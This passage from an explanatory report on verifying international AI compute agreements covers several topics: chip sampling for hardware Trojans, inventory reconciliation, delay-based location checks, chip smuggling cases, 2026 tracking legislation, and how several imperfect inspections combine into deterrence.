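The block could be a decoy that matches its design perfectly while other circuits perform its function. Baker and colleagues therefore want the verifier to confirm that the block is properly connected to the rest of the chip and actually controls it. This means tracing the wires that lead in and out, which may run well beyond the block. A Trojan elsewhere could also feed false data to an unaltered block, and inspecting the block alone would not reveal it.

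Designers could make this check easier by putting security features in dedicated blocks with a published design. Petrie and Aarne suggest this because they think features spread throughout a chip are harder for outsiders to audit. Their suggestion conflicts with Petrie's plan to scatter thousands of small security blocks through a chip so that an owner cannot find and disable them all.

### Choosing the sample

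Neither side should choose the sample alone, because the owner could hand over only chips that have not been tampered with, and the verifier could pick chips that the owner needs for important work. Instead, the parties can first fix a numbered list of all the chips and then draw numbers with a coin-flip protocol like the active warden's, whose result neither side can control. If the draw picks 8,700, the chip with that number on the list is taken apart.

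*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, the notes of a workshop on this problem, proposes registering every chip in a batch before a public random draw decides which to analyse. If the draw came first, a dishonest supplier could put its altered chips among those not selected. For the same reason, inspectors should sample chips already in use as well as chips leaving the factory.

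The owner might claim that chip 8,700 burned out and that they threw it away. An agreement could require the owner to keep failed chips in a sealed store, where inspectors could still select them for the sample. It could also count any missing chip as altered.

Concentrating the altered chips in a few racks helps an owner if the inspectors collect all their samples from one rack. If all 2,000 are in 28 of the 695 racks, inspectors who choose a rack at random would pick one of the 28 only about 4% of the time. Concentrating the chips does not help against a random sample from the whole list, because they still make up 4% of it.

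Sampling the whole stock is a poor way to find a few altered chips in an important position. Suppose that 200 of the chips issue the licences for all the others and that the owner has altered 20 of them. To have a 95% chance of finding one in a sample of the whole stock, the inspectors would need to take apart about 7,000 chips. If they sampled the 200 separately, 29 would be enough. Flashbots also suggests assigning new chips to buyers at random, so that a dishonest maker cannot send altered ones to a particular target. In a data centre, the parties could assign chips to racks at random for the same reason. Flashbots would also let whistleblowers nominate particular chips for testing, which could find an alteration too rare for random sampling.

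### Getting the right chip to the laboratory

After the draw picks chip 8,700, the owner might remove it and hand over an untampered spare with the same label, so an inspector should watch the removal. Just before the technician switches the chip off, the inspector can request a fresh attestation report from it. An owner with a stolen identity key could fake this report, so it supports the inspector's observation but cannot replace it. After the removal, both sides can seal the chip in a container and accompany it to the laboratory.

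A destroyed chip can also no longer prove its identity. If the inspectors report a Trojan, the owner can reply that the pictures show some other chip. The owner may be right, since a verifier who wanted an excuse to leave the agreement could frame the owner. The workshop notes record several ideas but no settled answer. The laboratory could stop halfway and keep the rest of the chip as evidence, the manufacturer could build a watermark into the hardware, or the inspectors could do the whole analysis in public, as in some election recounts. Flashbots also mentions microscopes that sign their own images, and proposes that a second verifier check any chip the first reports as altered.

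For rival states, the most practical option may be a laboratory where staff from both sides are present throughout. If they take apart two or more chips from the same batch and find the same change in each, the owner will have more difficulty claiming that the chips were swapped. If the change is rare, they may not find a second example, so the parties would need to agree beforehand on what counts as proof.

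Inspectors can also be careless, or dishonest in the owner's favour. Flashbots proposes sending some of the chips that passed to a second inspector, and mixing in some chips that a manufacturer has deliberately altered. The altered chips would also provide an estimate of *p*. If the inspectors find 16 of 20 planted changes, *p* is about 80% for changes of that kind. However, according to the workshop notes, planting altered chips needs the manufacturer's help and could let an attacker pass off real Trojans as test pieces. The red team's method of giving the laboratory an altered layout file tests the inspectors just as well, without anyone having to make a dangerous chip.

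### Alterations after the inspection

Inspectors destroy every chip they examine, so nobody has looked inside the chips still in use. A clean sample in January is also weak evidence about chips that the owner replaced in March. Tamper-evident enclosures can reveal tampering between inspections, and Flashbots also suggests inspecting a new random sample every few months.

Repeated sampling need not destroy more chips. Instead of taking apart 76 chips at once, the inspectors could take apart 19 each quarter. If 4% of the chips stayed altered all year, each sample would have a 54% chance of including an altered chip, and the four together would have a chance of just over 95%. The owner would never know that inspections were over. However, an alteration that one large sample would probably reveal at the start of the year might not be found until the end.

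### Trade secrets

A full inspection needs the layout file and the circuit design, which are among a chip company's most valuable secrets. The shapes of the standard cells also reveal the factory's secrets about how it makes chips, and contracts normally forbid designers to publish layouts based on these cells. Flashbots warns that a factory might refuse to serve a designer who helped outsiders check its chips.

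One remedy is for the factory to give the files to a small committee, which confirms that the layout follows from a published circuit and that a set of images matches the layout. Inspectors can then compare other chips with the approved images without seeing the files. One honest member would be enough to expose a false match, but if the factory chooses the members, the verifier may not trust any of them. In an agreement between states, each side would want to appoint some of the members. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace the committee, although Flashbots expects it would need a great deal of computing.

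Secrecy may also be a smaller problem than it seems. A state that can buy an AI chip can already take it apart and photograph it, so companies would mainly be newly disclosing the design files. Baker and colleagues add that, according to press reports, thieves have already stolen much of the design information for leading AI chips. Companies might still object to handing over the rest, but they would reveal much less if they disclosed only the design of the security block.

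### Taps and sensors

The same arithmetic applies to the verifier's own instruments, but here the owner fears a hidden function. Baker and colleagues suggest that the owner scan every device and completely disassemble a random sample. Taps and sensors suit this better than AI chips because they are cheaper and simpler, and the parties can order more than they need.

Suppose the running case needs 195 taps, one for each group of 256 chips, at an illustrative $4,000 each. To let the owner take 299 apart, the parties could order 494 and install 195 chosen at random. The destroyed taps would cost $1.2 million, compared with $9 million for the same number of AI chips. If the verifier had rigged five of the 494, and the owner could recognise a rigged tap, the owner would have about a 1% chance of missing all five. A single rigged tap would have a 39% chance of being installed in the data centre,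 so the owner would still need to limit what any one tap could send out.

Spares also allow frequent testing. Each month, the owner could remove a few working taps, replace them from the sealed stock and take them apart, without interrupting much of the data centre's work. Taking apart an AI chip destroys $30,000 worth of computing hardware, so sampling AI chips makes most sense when a new batch arrives, after a suspicious repair, or when another check casts doubt on a particular group.

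## How can inspectors tell whether chips are missing from the records?

Taps, power meters and chip inspections cover only the chips that inspectors know about. If the owner in the running case kept another 10,000 chips in an undeclared building, inspectors could monitor all 50,000 declared chips perfectly and still miss 21.6 million chip-hours of forbidden work in 90 days. Baker and colleagues add that an owner could spread hidden chips over many places.

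The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material in the 1980s, but those checks did not reveal the secret weapons programme that inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in the states that accept it.

For chips, the main proposal is inventory reconciliation, which compares records of chips made, shipped, installed and scrapped with a physical count.

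### The balance equation

For any owner and any period, the records should satisfy a simple equation:

expected stock = opening stock + chips received − chips shipped out − chips scrapped

Suppose an owner starts the year with 40,000 chips, receives 12,000, ships out 2,000 and scraps 500. The owner should have 49,500 left. If inspectors count 49,300, the owner has to explain what happened to the other 200.

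A clerk may have entered a delivery twice by mistake, or a repair shop may have some of the missing chips. Inspectors can check the delivery notes and visit the repair shop. Even if they never find the 200 chips, that is too few for large-scale use. But honest mistakes should sometimes make the count higher than the books and sometimes lower. If an owner comes up 200 short every year, it could have 2,000 hidden chips after ten years, so inspectors should keep a running total of the differences. A count above 49,500 also needs an explanation, because it means chips have arrived without a record.

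The equation cannot reveal chips that the owner never recorded. If the owner receives 14,000 chips, records 12,000 and sends the other 2,000 directly to a hidden site, its records will still balance. Inspectors would need the seller's record of 14,000 to notice the gap.

### What carries over from nuclear accounting

The method comes from nuclear material accounting. Operators record the nuclear material that enters and leaves each part of a plant, and measure the stock at regular intervals. Inspectors call the difference between the recorded and measured amounts "material unaccounted for".

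At a plant that dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts is almost never zero, because nobody can measure liquids and powders exactly. A 1% error on 8,000 kg of plutonium a year is 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Most power reactors keep their fuel in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count, so any difference needs an explanation. Inspectors can also count chips one by one, so measurement error can't explain a missing chip.

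In other ways, chips are harder to control. Plutonium is radioactive and leaves traces that inspectors can find by wiping a surface with a cloth, but chips leave no such traces. Few organisations may legally hold plutonium, while many companies buy, rent out and resell chips. Chips are also easy to move. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so two lorries could carry the 250 servers needed for 2,000 chips. But plutonium remains usable for thousands of years, while a chip loses much of its value within several years as faster ones appear, so a mistake in the chip records matters less as time passes.

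### From wafer to scrap

A chip passes through many companies before it reaches a data centre, and each of them keeps records for its own purposes.

| Stage | Independent record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer (the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips) | Wafers started, and the share of chips that work (the yield) | More chips made than the company reported |
| Memory | Memory stacks shipped to the packaging plant | More chips finished than the company reported |
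| Packaging | Chips assembled and tested, with serial numbers | Which individual chips exist |
| Server assembly | Purchases of boards, cases and network cards | Servers built off the books |
| Sale and shipping | Invoices, export declarations and import declarations | Chips that never reached the stated buyer |
| Installation | Grid connections, transformers and cooling equipment | Sites too large for their declared stock |
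| Resale | The seller's and the buyer's books | Buyers who cannot produce the chips |
| Destruction | A witnessed list of destroyed chips | Chips reported as scrap but kept |

Two of these records together can expose a false total. Suppose a factory starts 1,300 wafers, each with room for 60 large chips, and 70% of the chips work. The factory has made 54,600 working chips, but the company reports only 50,000 and says the yield was 64%. Yields vary and companies keep them secret, so inspectors could not reject this claim using the wafer records alone.

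The memory records are harder to explain away. An H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory that sits beside the processor. If the memory makers delivered 280,000 stacks and the packaging plant spoiled 2.5% of them, the remaining 273,000 were enough for 54,600 chips, but 50,000 chips would use only 250,000 stacks. To explain the difference, the company would have to claim that the plant spoiled nearly 11% of the stacks, or that about 23,000 were still in a warehouse, where inspectors could count them.

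This comparison works because different companies, often in different countries, keep the records. A state that made its own processors and memory could order all the companies involved to falsify their records in the same way. Inspectors would then have to rely more on records of imported manufacturing equipment, on signs of large new power connections and on intelligence.

Insiders can also corrupt a record that seems independent. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March 2026 with illegally exporting NVIDIA chips to China. If the charge is true, a server maker's records might not be a reliable check on its customers.

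Production records also do not show who has the missing chips, because factories supply many customers. If 4,600 more chips were made than declared, inspectors need a list of individual chips and their owners to narrow down who has them.

### Making each chip count once

A registry would list every chip's identity, owner and location, and both the seller and the buyer would have to report each sale. A printed serial number is not enough to identify a chip, because smugglers can relabel it. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says smugglers usually import chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, through a distributor or shell company, then relabel them and ship them to China. The shell company then disappears.

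Relabelling does not change the identity key inside a chip, so an inspector can request an attestation report from the chip and compare it with the registry. If the same identity appears in two places at once, someone has probably copied a key. Inspectors could also photograph tiny irregularities on the chip or its package at the factory and check the chip against the photographs later, which would help identify chips that no longer work.

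Inspectors should randomly check both the registry and the hall. They can discover missing chips by picking registry entries and asking to see the chips, and unregistered chips by picking chips in the hall and looking them up. The sampling formula for taking chips apart applies here too, but these checks leave the chips intact, so inspectors can use larger samples. If 200 of 49,500 chips were missing, inspectors would need to check about 740 entries to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, which a small team could probably do in a few days.

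An owner might move chips from one hall to another ahead of the inspectors so that the same chips are counted twice. To prevent this, inspectors can ban movements during the count or challenge the chips in every hall at the same moment. Chips in storage cannot respond to a challenge, so inspectors have to seal the storeroom and count those chips by hand.

### Verified destruction

An owner can easily hide chips by reporting them as scrapped, because the balance equation subtracts every chip reported as destroyed. An owner who falsely reported scrapping 500 chips a year would be hiding 2,000 after four years.

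Inspectors could guard against this by witnessing the destruction:

1. The owner lists the chips it wants to scrap and keeps them in a sealed store until an inspector arrives.
2. The inspector asks each working chip to sign a random number. For a dead chip, the inspector compares its physical marks with the factory's record.
3. A machine cuts or crushes the processor itself. Breaking only the circuit board would leave the processor and its memory available for reuse.
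4. Both sides sign the list of destroyed identities, and the registry marks those chips as permanently out of use.

Inventory checks are weakest for dead chips, because an owner could buy broken chips cheaply, pass them off as failed chips from its own stock and keep the working ones. Reliable physical marks would prevent this, but inspectors would need a record of each chip's marks from before it failed. Inspectors can also compare failure rates. An owner that scraps 4% of its chips each year when others with similar equipment scrap 1% deserves a closer look.

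### Chips sold before any registry

A new registry would start out missing the millions of chips that companies have already sold. Inspectors could begin with the makers' sales records, ask every large buyer to declare its stock, and trace resales from there. But some buyers will have gone bankrupt, lost their paperwork or thrown chips away without recording it.

NVIDIA shipped roughly 4 million chips to data centres in 2023. If a registration drive accounted for 95% of that number, 200,000 would remain unexplained, four times the stock in the running case. Most of these might be broken or spread among small users, but it would be dangerous if someone had collected several thousand of them in one place, and inspectors cannot tell from the missing total whether this has happened.

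The gap would matter less as the old chips failed or fell behind newer ones. Makers could speed this up by offering repairs and software updates only for registered chips, and if future chips needed operating licences, hidden ones would eventually stop working.

Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work, which could all help to find undeclared sites without new technology. They are uncertain how well whistleblowing and interviews would work, since that depends on how many people know about the violation, and on how loyal they are or how well they lie. Even a hall of 2,000 chips needs drivers, electricians and engineers, although an authoritarian state could threaten them into silence. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines collected in export-control cases.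 The bill still needed to pass the House of Representatives and be signed by the president.

### Timing a chip's reply

A location check uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a random number to the chip, the chip signs it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Since the signal cannot travel faster than light, the chip must lie within a certain distance:

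distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows for a distance of up to 100 km. Suppose a chip is recorded as being in Malaysia, and a server in Singapore receives its reply 6 milliseconds after sending it a message. The chip can be no more than 600 km away by fibre, or 900 km if the owner uses faster radio links. Both limits rule out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore. Each server's limit defines a circle around it, and if several servers test the chip, it must lie where all their circles overlap.

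The owner can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive faster than physics allows. A slow reply does not prove that a chip has moved, because internet routes are indirect and signing takes time. An extra 10 milliseconds would add 1,000 km to the fibre limit, so an honest owner with a poor connection might need an inspector's visit. A cautious verifier would not subtract an allowance for signing time, since the owner might have sped up the signing.

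NVIDIA's location software also measures delay, in this case between a chip and NVIDIA's servers, and can indicate which country the chip is in, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, which cites Reuters. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* compares its accuracy to that of IP geolocation, which estimates a device's position from its internet address. IP geolocation usually gets the country right but can place a device in the wrong city.

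Transformer reports that companies already use delay-based checks commercially, and that developers have demonstrated them for AI security on H100s. A demonstration with a cooperative operator shows that the measurement works, but it doesn't show how well the check would hold up against an owner who tried to defeat it, for example with a stolen identity key.

Country-level accuracy suits export controls, where the violation is moving a chip across a border. It is much less useful between the rivals in the running case, because the owner could hide its chips in its own country. Moving 2,000 chips to a secret hall 30 km away would change the round-trip time by about 0.3 milliseconds, which ordinary network delays could easily hide. A landmark inside the inspected building would help only if the chips replied very quickly and predictably. Inspectors can't locate a chip that never replies, so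 they still need a list of the chips that should reply.

### Evidence of diverted chips

Smuggling cases provide some evidence of how many chips can get past current controls. Most published figures are in dollars, so the chip counts below assume a price of $30,000 per chip. These counts are probably too high where the dollar figure includes whole servers.

Individual criminal cases are at the lower end. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 American authorities arrested a man they accuse of sending servers worth over $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. Servers of that value would contain about 10,000 chips. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 over chips worth billions of dollars.

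Other figures come from journalists and from politicians who cite published reports. Transformer cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found that about 33,000 NVIDIA chips, worth $1 billion, had secretly reached China in three months. The office of Mike Rounds, the senator behind the whistleblower bill, refers to at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each, which implies at least 27,000 chips. The largest figure, which El Español attributes to Reuters, is at least $7.5 billion in shipments to Chinese companies, or 250,000 chips, and concerns a single businesswoman connected with Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of NVIDIA. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation and says it complies with export law.

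These figures cannot be added together, because some may describe the same chips. They are also not estimates of the total, because prosecutors count what they think they can prove and journalists count what they learn from documents and informants. Neither method covers smuggling that nobody noticed. Allegations may also turn out to be false or exaggerated.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company called the known diversion "insignificant" compared with the capacity China already had. Headlines in CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* indicate that by early December Huang had acknowledged that some chips had gone to China. Even 250,000 diverted chips would be only about 6% of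 NVIDIA's shipments in 2023, but they would be five times the stock of the declared data centre in the running case.

Random visits would give a better estimate. If inspectors picked 100 exported chips at random and could not find three of them, the most likely share missing would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.5%. Out of 4 million chips, that is about 25,000 to 340,000 missing. Checking 1,000 chips and finding 30 missing would narrow the range to about 80,000 to 170,000. NVIDIA already visits customers after shipment to check that its products are still there, but these visits can support such an estimate only if the company chooses the chips at random and publishes the results.

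### Tracking rules at the end of 2026

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is the main American attempt to make chip tracking compulsory. The original Senate text would have required location verification on covered chips within 180 days of becoming law. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer version by 42 votes to 0. According to ZDNet Korea, this version does not require companies to build in tracking technology or remote shutdown, and their existing security practices can satisfy it. Infobae lists three permitted ways to establish where chips are: inspections, signals from the chips, and sworn statements by companies, which leave the government relying on the companies' word.

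By early December, the Act's chances of becoming law had improved. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to people familiar with the talks. Congress had not yet released or passed the final bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, so it would do little for a rival that wanted to check chips inside the United States.

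In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Act, later said that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". NVIDIA did not confirm his account, and Foster said that the company had put nothing in writing. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, found signals from the chips to be the cheapest of the three options.

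NVIDIA first offered its chip-monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, as an option for customers. On 30 November 2026, it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use it. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips during Commerce Department audits. It covered over 100,000 data-centre chips, or about 2.5% of the number NVIDIA shipped in 2023 alone. NVIDIA had not disclosed any penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

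The operator installs the software on its own machines, where it collects readings and runs attestation checks daily or on demand. The code is public, so a customer can see what data leaves its site. NVIDIA supports attestation in this service only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The service can list the H100s in the running case, but without the signed evidence that would make the list hard to falsify. It does not show chips that the operator never enrols.

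Knowing a chip's location also would not show who uses it. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that some Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad instead of buying chips. The rented chips can stay at the location listed in their export papers.

None of these measures creates an official registry of every AI chip and its owner. Fleet Intelligence is one company's record of the chips its customers enrol, and it does not cover processors from Google, AMD or Huawei. An agreement between the United States and China would need to count all AI chips, including those that each country makes for itself.

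## How much assurance do several imperfect checks give together?

None of the checks described so far would catch every violation. But an owner who wants to hide a violation has to get past every check that applies to it, for as long as the violation lasts.

### Deterring an owner who fears discovery

Cryptographers have traditionally planned for two kinds of opponent. A semi-honest opponent follows the rules but tries to learn secrets from the messages it sees, while a malicious opponent does anything that might work. Protocols that protect against malicious opponents are often too slow to use. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell proposed planning for an opponent in between, who will cheat in any way available but does not want to be caught. They think this describes many companies, politicians and diplomats.

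Under their definition, a scheme has a deterrence factor of ε if the honest side catches any attempt to cheat with a probability of at least ε. An attempt that goes uncaught may succeed completely. In their main example, one party prepares a scrambled program that both will use to compute a joint result from their private data. It sends two copies, and the other party opens one at random to check it. If one copy is rigged, the chance of opening it is 1/2, so ε = 1/2. Sending ten copies and opening nine raises ε to 9/10. The simplest version takes about twice as much work as a scheme that protects only against semi-honest opponents.

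For an owner of AI chips, let p be the chance of detection, C the cost of being caught and G the gain from cheating. Cheating does not pay if

p × C > G.

If the owner would gain 10 from a violation and lose 25 if caught, any chance of being caught above 40% is enough to deter them, so even a check that misses half of all violations would work. If being caught also deprived the owner of the gain, a 29% chance would be enough. Repeated checks help too. If each monthly inspection has an independent 20% chance of catching a continuing violation, the chance of catching it within six months is 74%.

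This reasoning fails if the owner values G above C, because then no p is high enough. A state might do so if it expected a decisive lead from one secret training run. C also depends on how other states respond when they discover a violation, which *How to Catch a GPU* does not analyse. And the owner acts on its own estimate of p. It could buy copies of the taps and sensors, practise on them in secret, and use only the methods that worked.

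### Independent checks and shared weaknesses

Suppose, for illustration, that a power monitor has a 50% chance of catching a hidden training run, a network tap 40% and a set of cameras 30%. If the three checks are independent, the chance that all of them miss the run is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21. Together they therefore have a 79% chance of catching the run, compared with 50% for the power monitor alone.

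Now suppose one company supplies all three checks, and the owner may have corrupted that company so that none of the checks works. In the table, the checks' overall chances stay at 50%, 40% and 30%, and only the chance of this shared failure changes.

| Chance that all three fail together | Combined chance of detection | Gain over the power monitor alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79% | 29 points |
| 10% | 75% | 25 points |
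| 25% | 68% | 18 points |
| 40% | 58% | 8 points |
| 50% | 50% | None |

In the 40% row, the checks must catch 83%, 67% and 50% of violations when the supplier is honest to reach the same overall figures. Together they then catch 97% of violations when the supplier is honest, but that is only 60% of the time, so they catch 58% overall. Even this average overstates the protection against an owner who has corrupted the supplier, because that owner knows it and faces no risk of detection from these checks.

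A shared key has the same effect. If the tap and the power monitor sign their records with one key, anyone who steals it can forge both sets of records. A shared inspector, who might check the seals, count the chips and witness the calibration of the power monitor, has the same effect too. Baker and colleagues describe taps and power sensors as largely independent layers, but both would probably send their evidence to trusted clusters for analysis, so an owner who subverted the clusters could defeat both layers.

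Some shared parts are hard to remove. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider two guarantee processors, one from each rival bloc, that must agree before a chip can run. The circuit that compares them still needs an enclosure that both blocs trust. They suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's, or having each bloc design the enclosures for its rival's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. They advise against having each bloc design the processors for its rival's chips, because a hidden flaw could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

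Nuclear inspectors seek independent evidence by using different kinds of sources. The IAEA compares what a state declares, what inspectors find, and what other sources report, such as news articles and information from other states (Krawec 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). A state can falsify its own declaration, but it has much less control over what inspectors find or other sources report.

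### Two violations compared

A combined figure such as 79% applies to only one kind of violation. The table compares a training run on 2,000 of the 50,000 declared chips with a hidden site of 10,000 chips.

| Measure | Training run on declared chips | Hidden site |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | No, because approved firmware can run either job | No, because the hidden chips send no reports |
| Network taps | Yes, if revealing data cross a tapped cable | No |
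| Power meters on declared racks | Probably, if the work is concentrated in a few racks | No |
| Taking sampled chips apart | Only if the owner altered the chips | No |
| Inventory reconciliation | No, because every chip is present | Yes, if the owner cannot falsify the makers' and sellers' records |
| Satellite images | No | Perhaps, if the site is large and not disguised |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Perhaps | Perhaps |

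For the hidden site, the 79% falls to zero. Only the measures in the last row could detect both violations, and nobody knows how well they would work.

A site of 10,000 chips is about the smallest that satellites can reliably find. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, such a site needs about 10 MW of cooling, usually from tall cooling towers, but the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have cooling towers. In one test, software that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

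*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could fully rule out a deliberately hidden site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has located the buildings that house only 15% of the total. *How to Catch a GPU* expects that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unexplained, enough for 100 hidden sites of 10,000 chips each.

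### Five alarms a day

Aumann and Lindell's definition also requires that the honest side never accuse an innocent party. Physical instruments cannot meet this requirement. If each of 50,000 devices gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, the verifier will receive an average of five false alarms a day, or 1,825 a year. If the owner cheated once a year and set off a single alarm, the verifier would have to find it among more than 1,800 false ones.

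The verifier can do better by watching the daily total of alarms. If the devices fail independently, 15 or more false alarms in one day should happen only about once in 12 years. A violation that gave each of 2,000 devices a 1% daily chance of an alarm would raise the average to about 25 a day, and the total would reach 15 on about 99 days in 100. But a heatwave or a faulty software update could also set off many alarms at once. An owner might also cause harmless alarms for months to get the verifier to raise its threshold.

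Requiring alarms from two checks reduces false alarms but misses more violations. Three independent checks on every device, each with the same false-alarm rate, would produce 15 false alarms a day, but two of them would falsely flag the same device only about once in 22 months. In the earlier example, however, the chance that at least two checks catch a violation is 35%, compared with 79% for at least one. A verifier could therefore respond to a single alarm with a simple enquiry and inspect only when at least two checks flag the same device.

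### From an alarm to a finding

An alarm deters cheating only if the verifier can establish what caused it. Suppose an owner can pass off half of all detected violations as malfunctions. The 79% chance of detection then leaves a 39.5% chance that the owner is held responsible, which is slightly too low to deter the owner in the example above. If the verifier treated every malfunction as cheating, the agreement would collapse within days.

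The proposed remedy is to agree beforehand on a series of steps that reveal progressively more and must end in a finding of fault or malice. In the running case, it might go like this:

1. The verifier repeats the test and compares the alarm with a list of known faults. The parties compile this list during trials, before the agreement takes effect.
2. The owner explains the alarm and puts the relevant records into the trusted cluster. The cluster releases only whether they support the explanation.
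3. The verifier challenges more records from the same rack and period, and compares them with readings from other instruments.
4. Inspectors visit at short notice and replace the instrument. If the alarms stop and the old instrument repeats them in a laboratory, the instrument was probably faulty. If the new one also gives alarms, inspectors examine the chips.
5. A panel that includes people from neither side decides between fault and malice by a fixed date.

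The owner could try to stop this process by refusing to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors in nuclear non-proliferation can presume that a refusal indicates a violation, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation.

The evidence may still be inconclusive at the deadline. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require the owner to switch off chips if the available checks cannot give enough assurance that they are not doing forbidden work, and inspectors would have to keep confirming that the chips are off. The owner would lose about 12,000 chip-hours, or 0.03% of the site's monthly total, if one rack of 72 chips were off for a week. Switching off the whole hall would be a serious penalty for what might be a broken sensor.

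A verifier could abuse these steps by inventing alarms to learn secrets or stop a rival's work. Limiting the number of inspections each year would reduce this risk, and so would letting outsiders check the evidence. Cryptographers have extended the covert model so that whoever catches a cheat gets a certificate that proves the cheating to third parties and can't be forged to frame an innocent party. A signed hash that doesn't match the owner's data comes fairly close to this, provided the tap was trustworthy. An odd power reading doesn't, because nobody can repeat the measurement.

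### What could be ready in months, and what would take years

The measures that are quickest to set up rely on people. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and interviews need relatively little preparation. Ansari thinks inspections are possible now, though they take a lot of labour and cannot monitor continuously. Krawec, who examined 24 IAEA tools, thinks independent researchers could build a public database of news reports, company announcements and shipping information within a year, without any government's consent. She considers compulsory hardware inventories much less feasible for now, because they need an international body with the power to demand them.

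The table combines published estimates for the technical measures with the prices in the running case.

| Measure | Time until use | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Taps on server and storage cables | Weeks or months to install, once someone has built a working system | $12–47 million |
| Tamper evidence for existing machines | 1–3 years | 2–10 person-years of development |
| Guarantee processors added to existing machines | 2–4 years | $75–150 million, plus 12–44 person-years of development |
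| Guarantee processors built into new chips | 3.7–7.9 years for the new chips to replace older ones | No separate estimate |

Cankaya's estimates for taps total 0.5 to 2% of a data centre's cost. The figure here applies that range to a site costing $2.3 billion, a quarter of the price of Colossus 1, which is four times larger. His installation time is a design goal. The $75–150 million is 5 to 10% of the price of the chips, a range that Aarne and Petrie use only to illustrate the cost of duplicating the security hardware.

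These figures suggest that time is a bigger obstacle than money. An agreement signed next year would have to start with inspectors, interviews, whatever taps were ready, and switching off chips that nobody could check. Rules that depend on finer measurements could follow. Harack and colleagues expect rules on data-centre computing to take about five years. But they find that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a shared goal, because the joint institution would show its members how it used those resources.

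Combining all the checks is even harder. Ansari cites an AI auditing framework whose highest level includes short-notice inspections, attestation, destructive testing and continuous monitoring for deception. The framework's developers describe that level as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

### Combined trials and funding

The closest thing to a combined trial is a pilot by the engineering company Amodo Design. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a system, still under construction, that combines network taps with re-execution on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. The system uses DiFR, which tolerates small rounding differences. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on wiping a machine's memory so it cannot hold hidden data. This is Amodo's own account, and it gives no detection rates. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing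 verification methods through experiments and real-world use. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes the engineers in this field as a small group.

Most public funding is for related problems. ARIA's Scaling Trust programme (ARIA, 2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for projects lasting three to 18 months. It is about AI agents that deal with one another, although its research strand includes ways to establish trust between digital systems and physical equipment. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* is a request for information from data-centre operators, hardware makers and verification specialists, and does not set up a trial.

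Companies and governments have expressed interest in such a system but have not committed to it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that staff at AI companies had called in a letter for internationally coordinated tools to verify a slowdown. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that nothing in the accord is legally binding and that the companies' only firm promise is to meet regularly.

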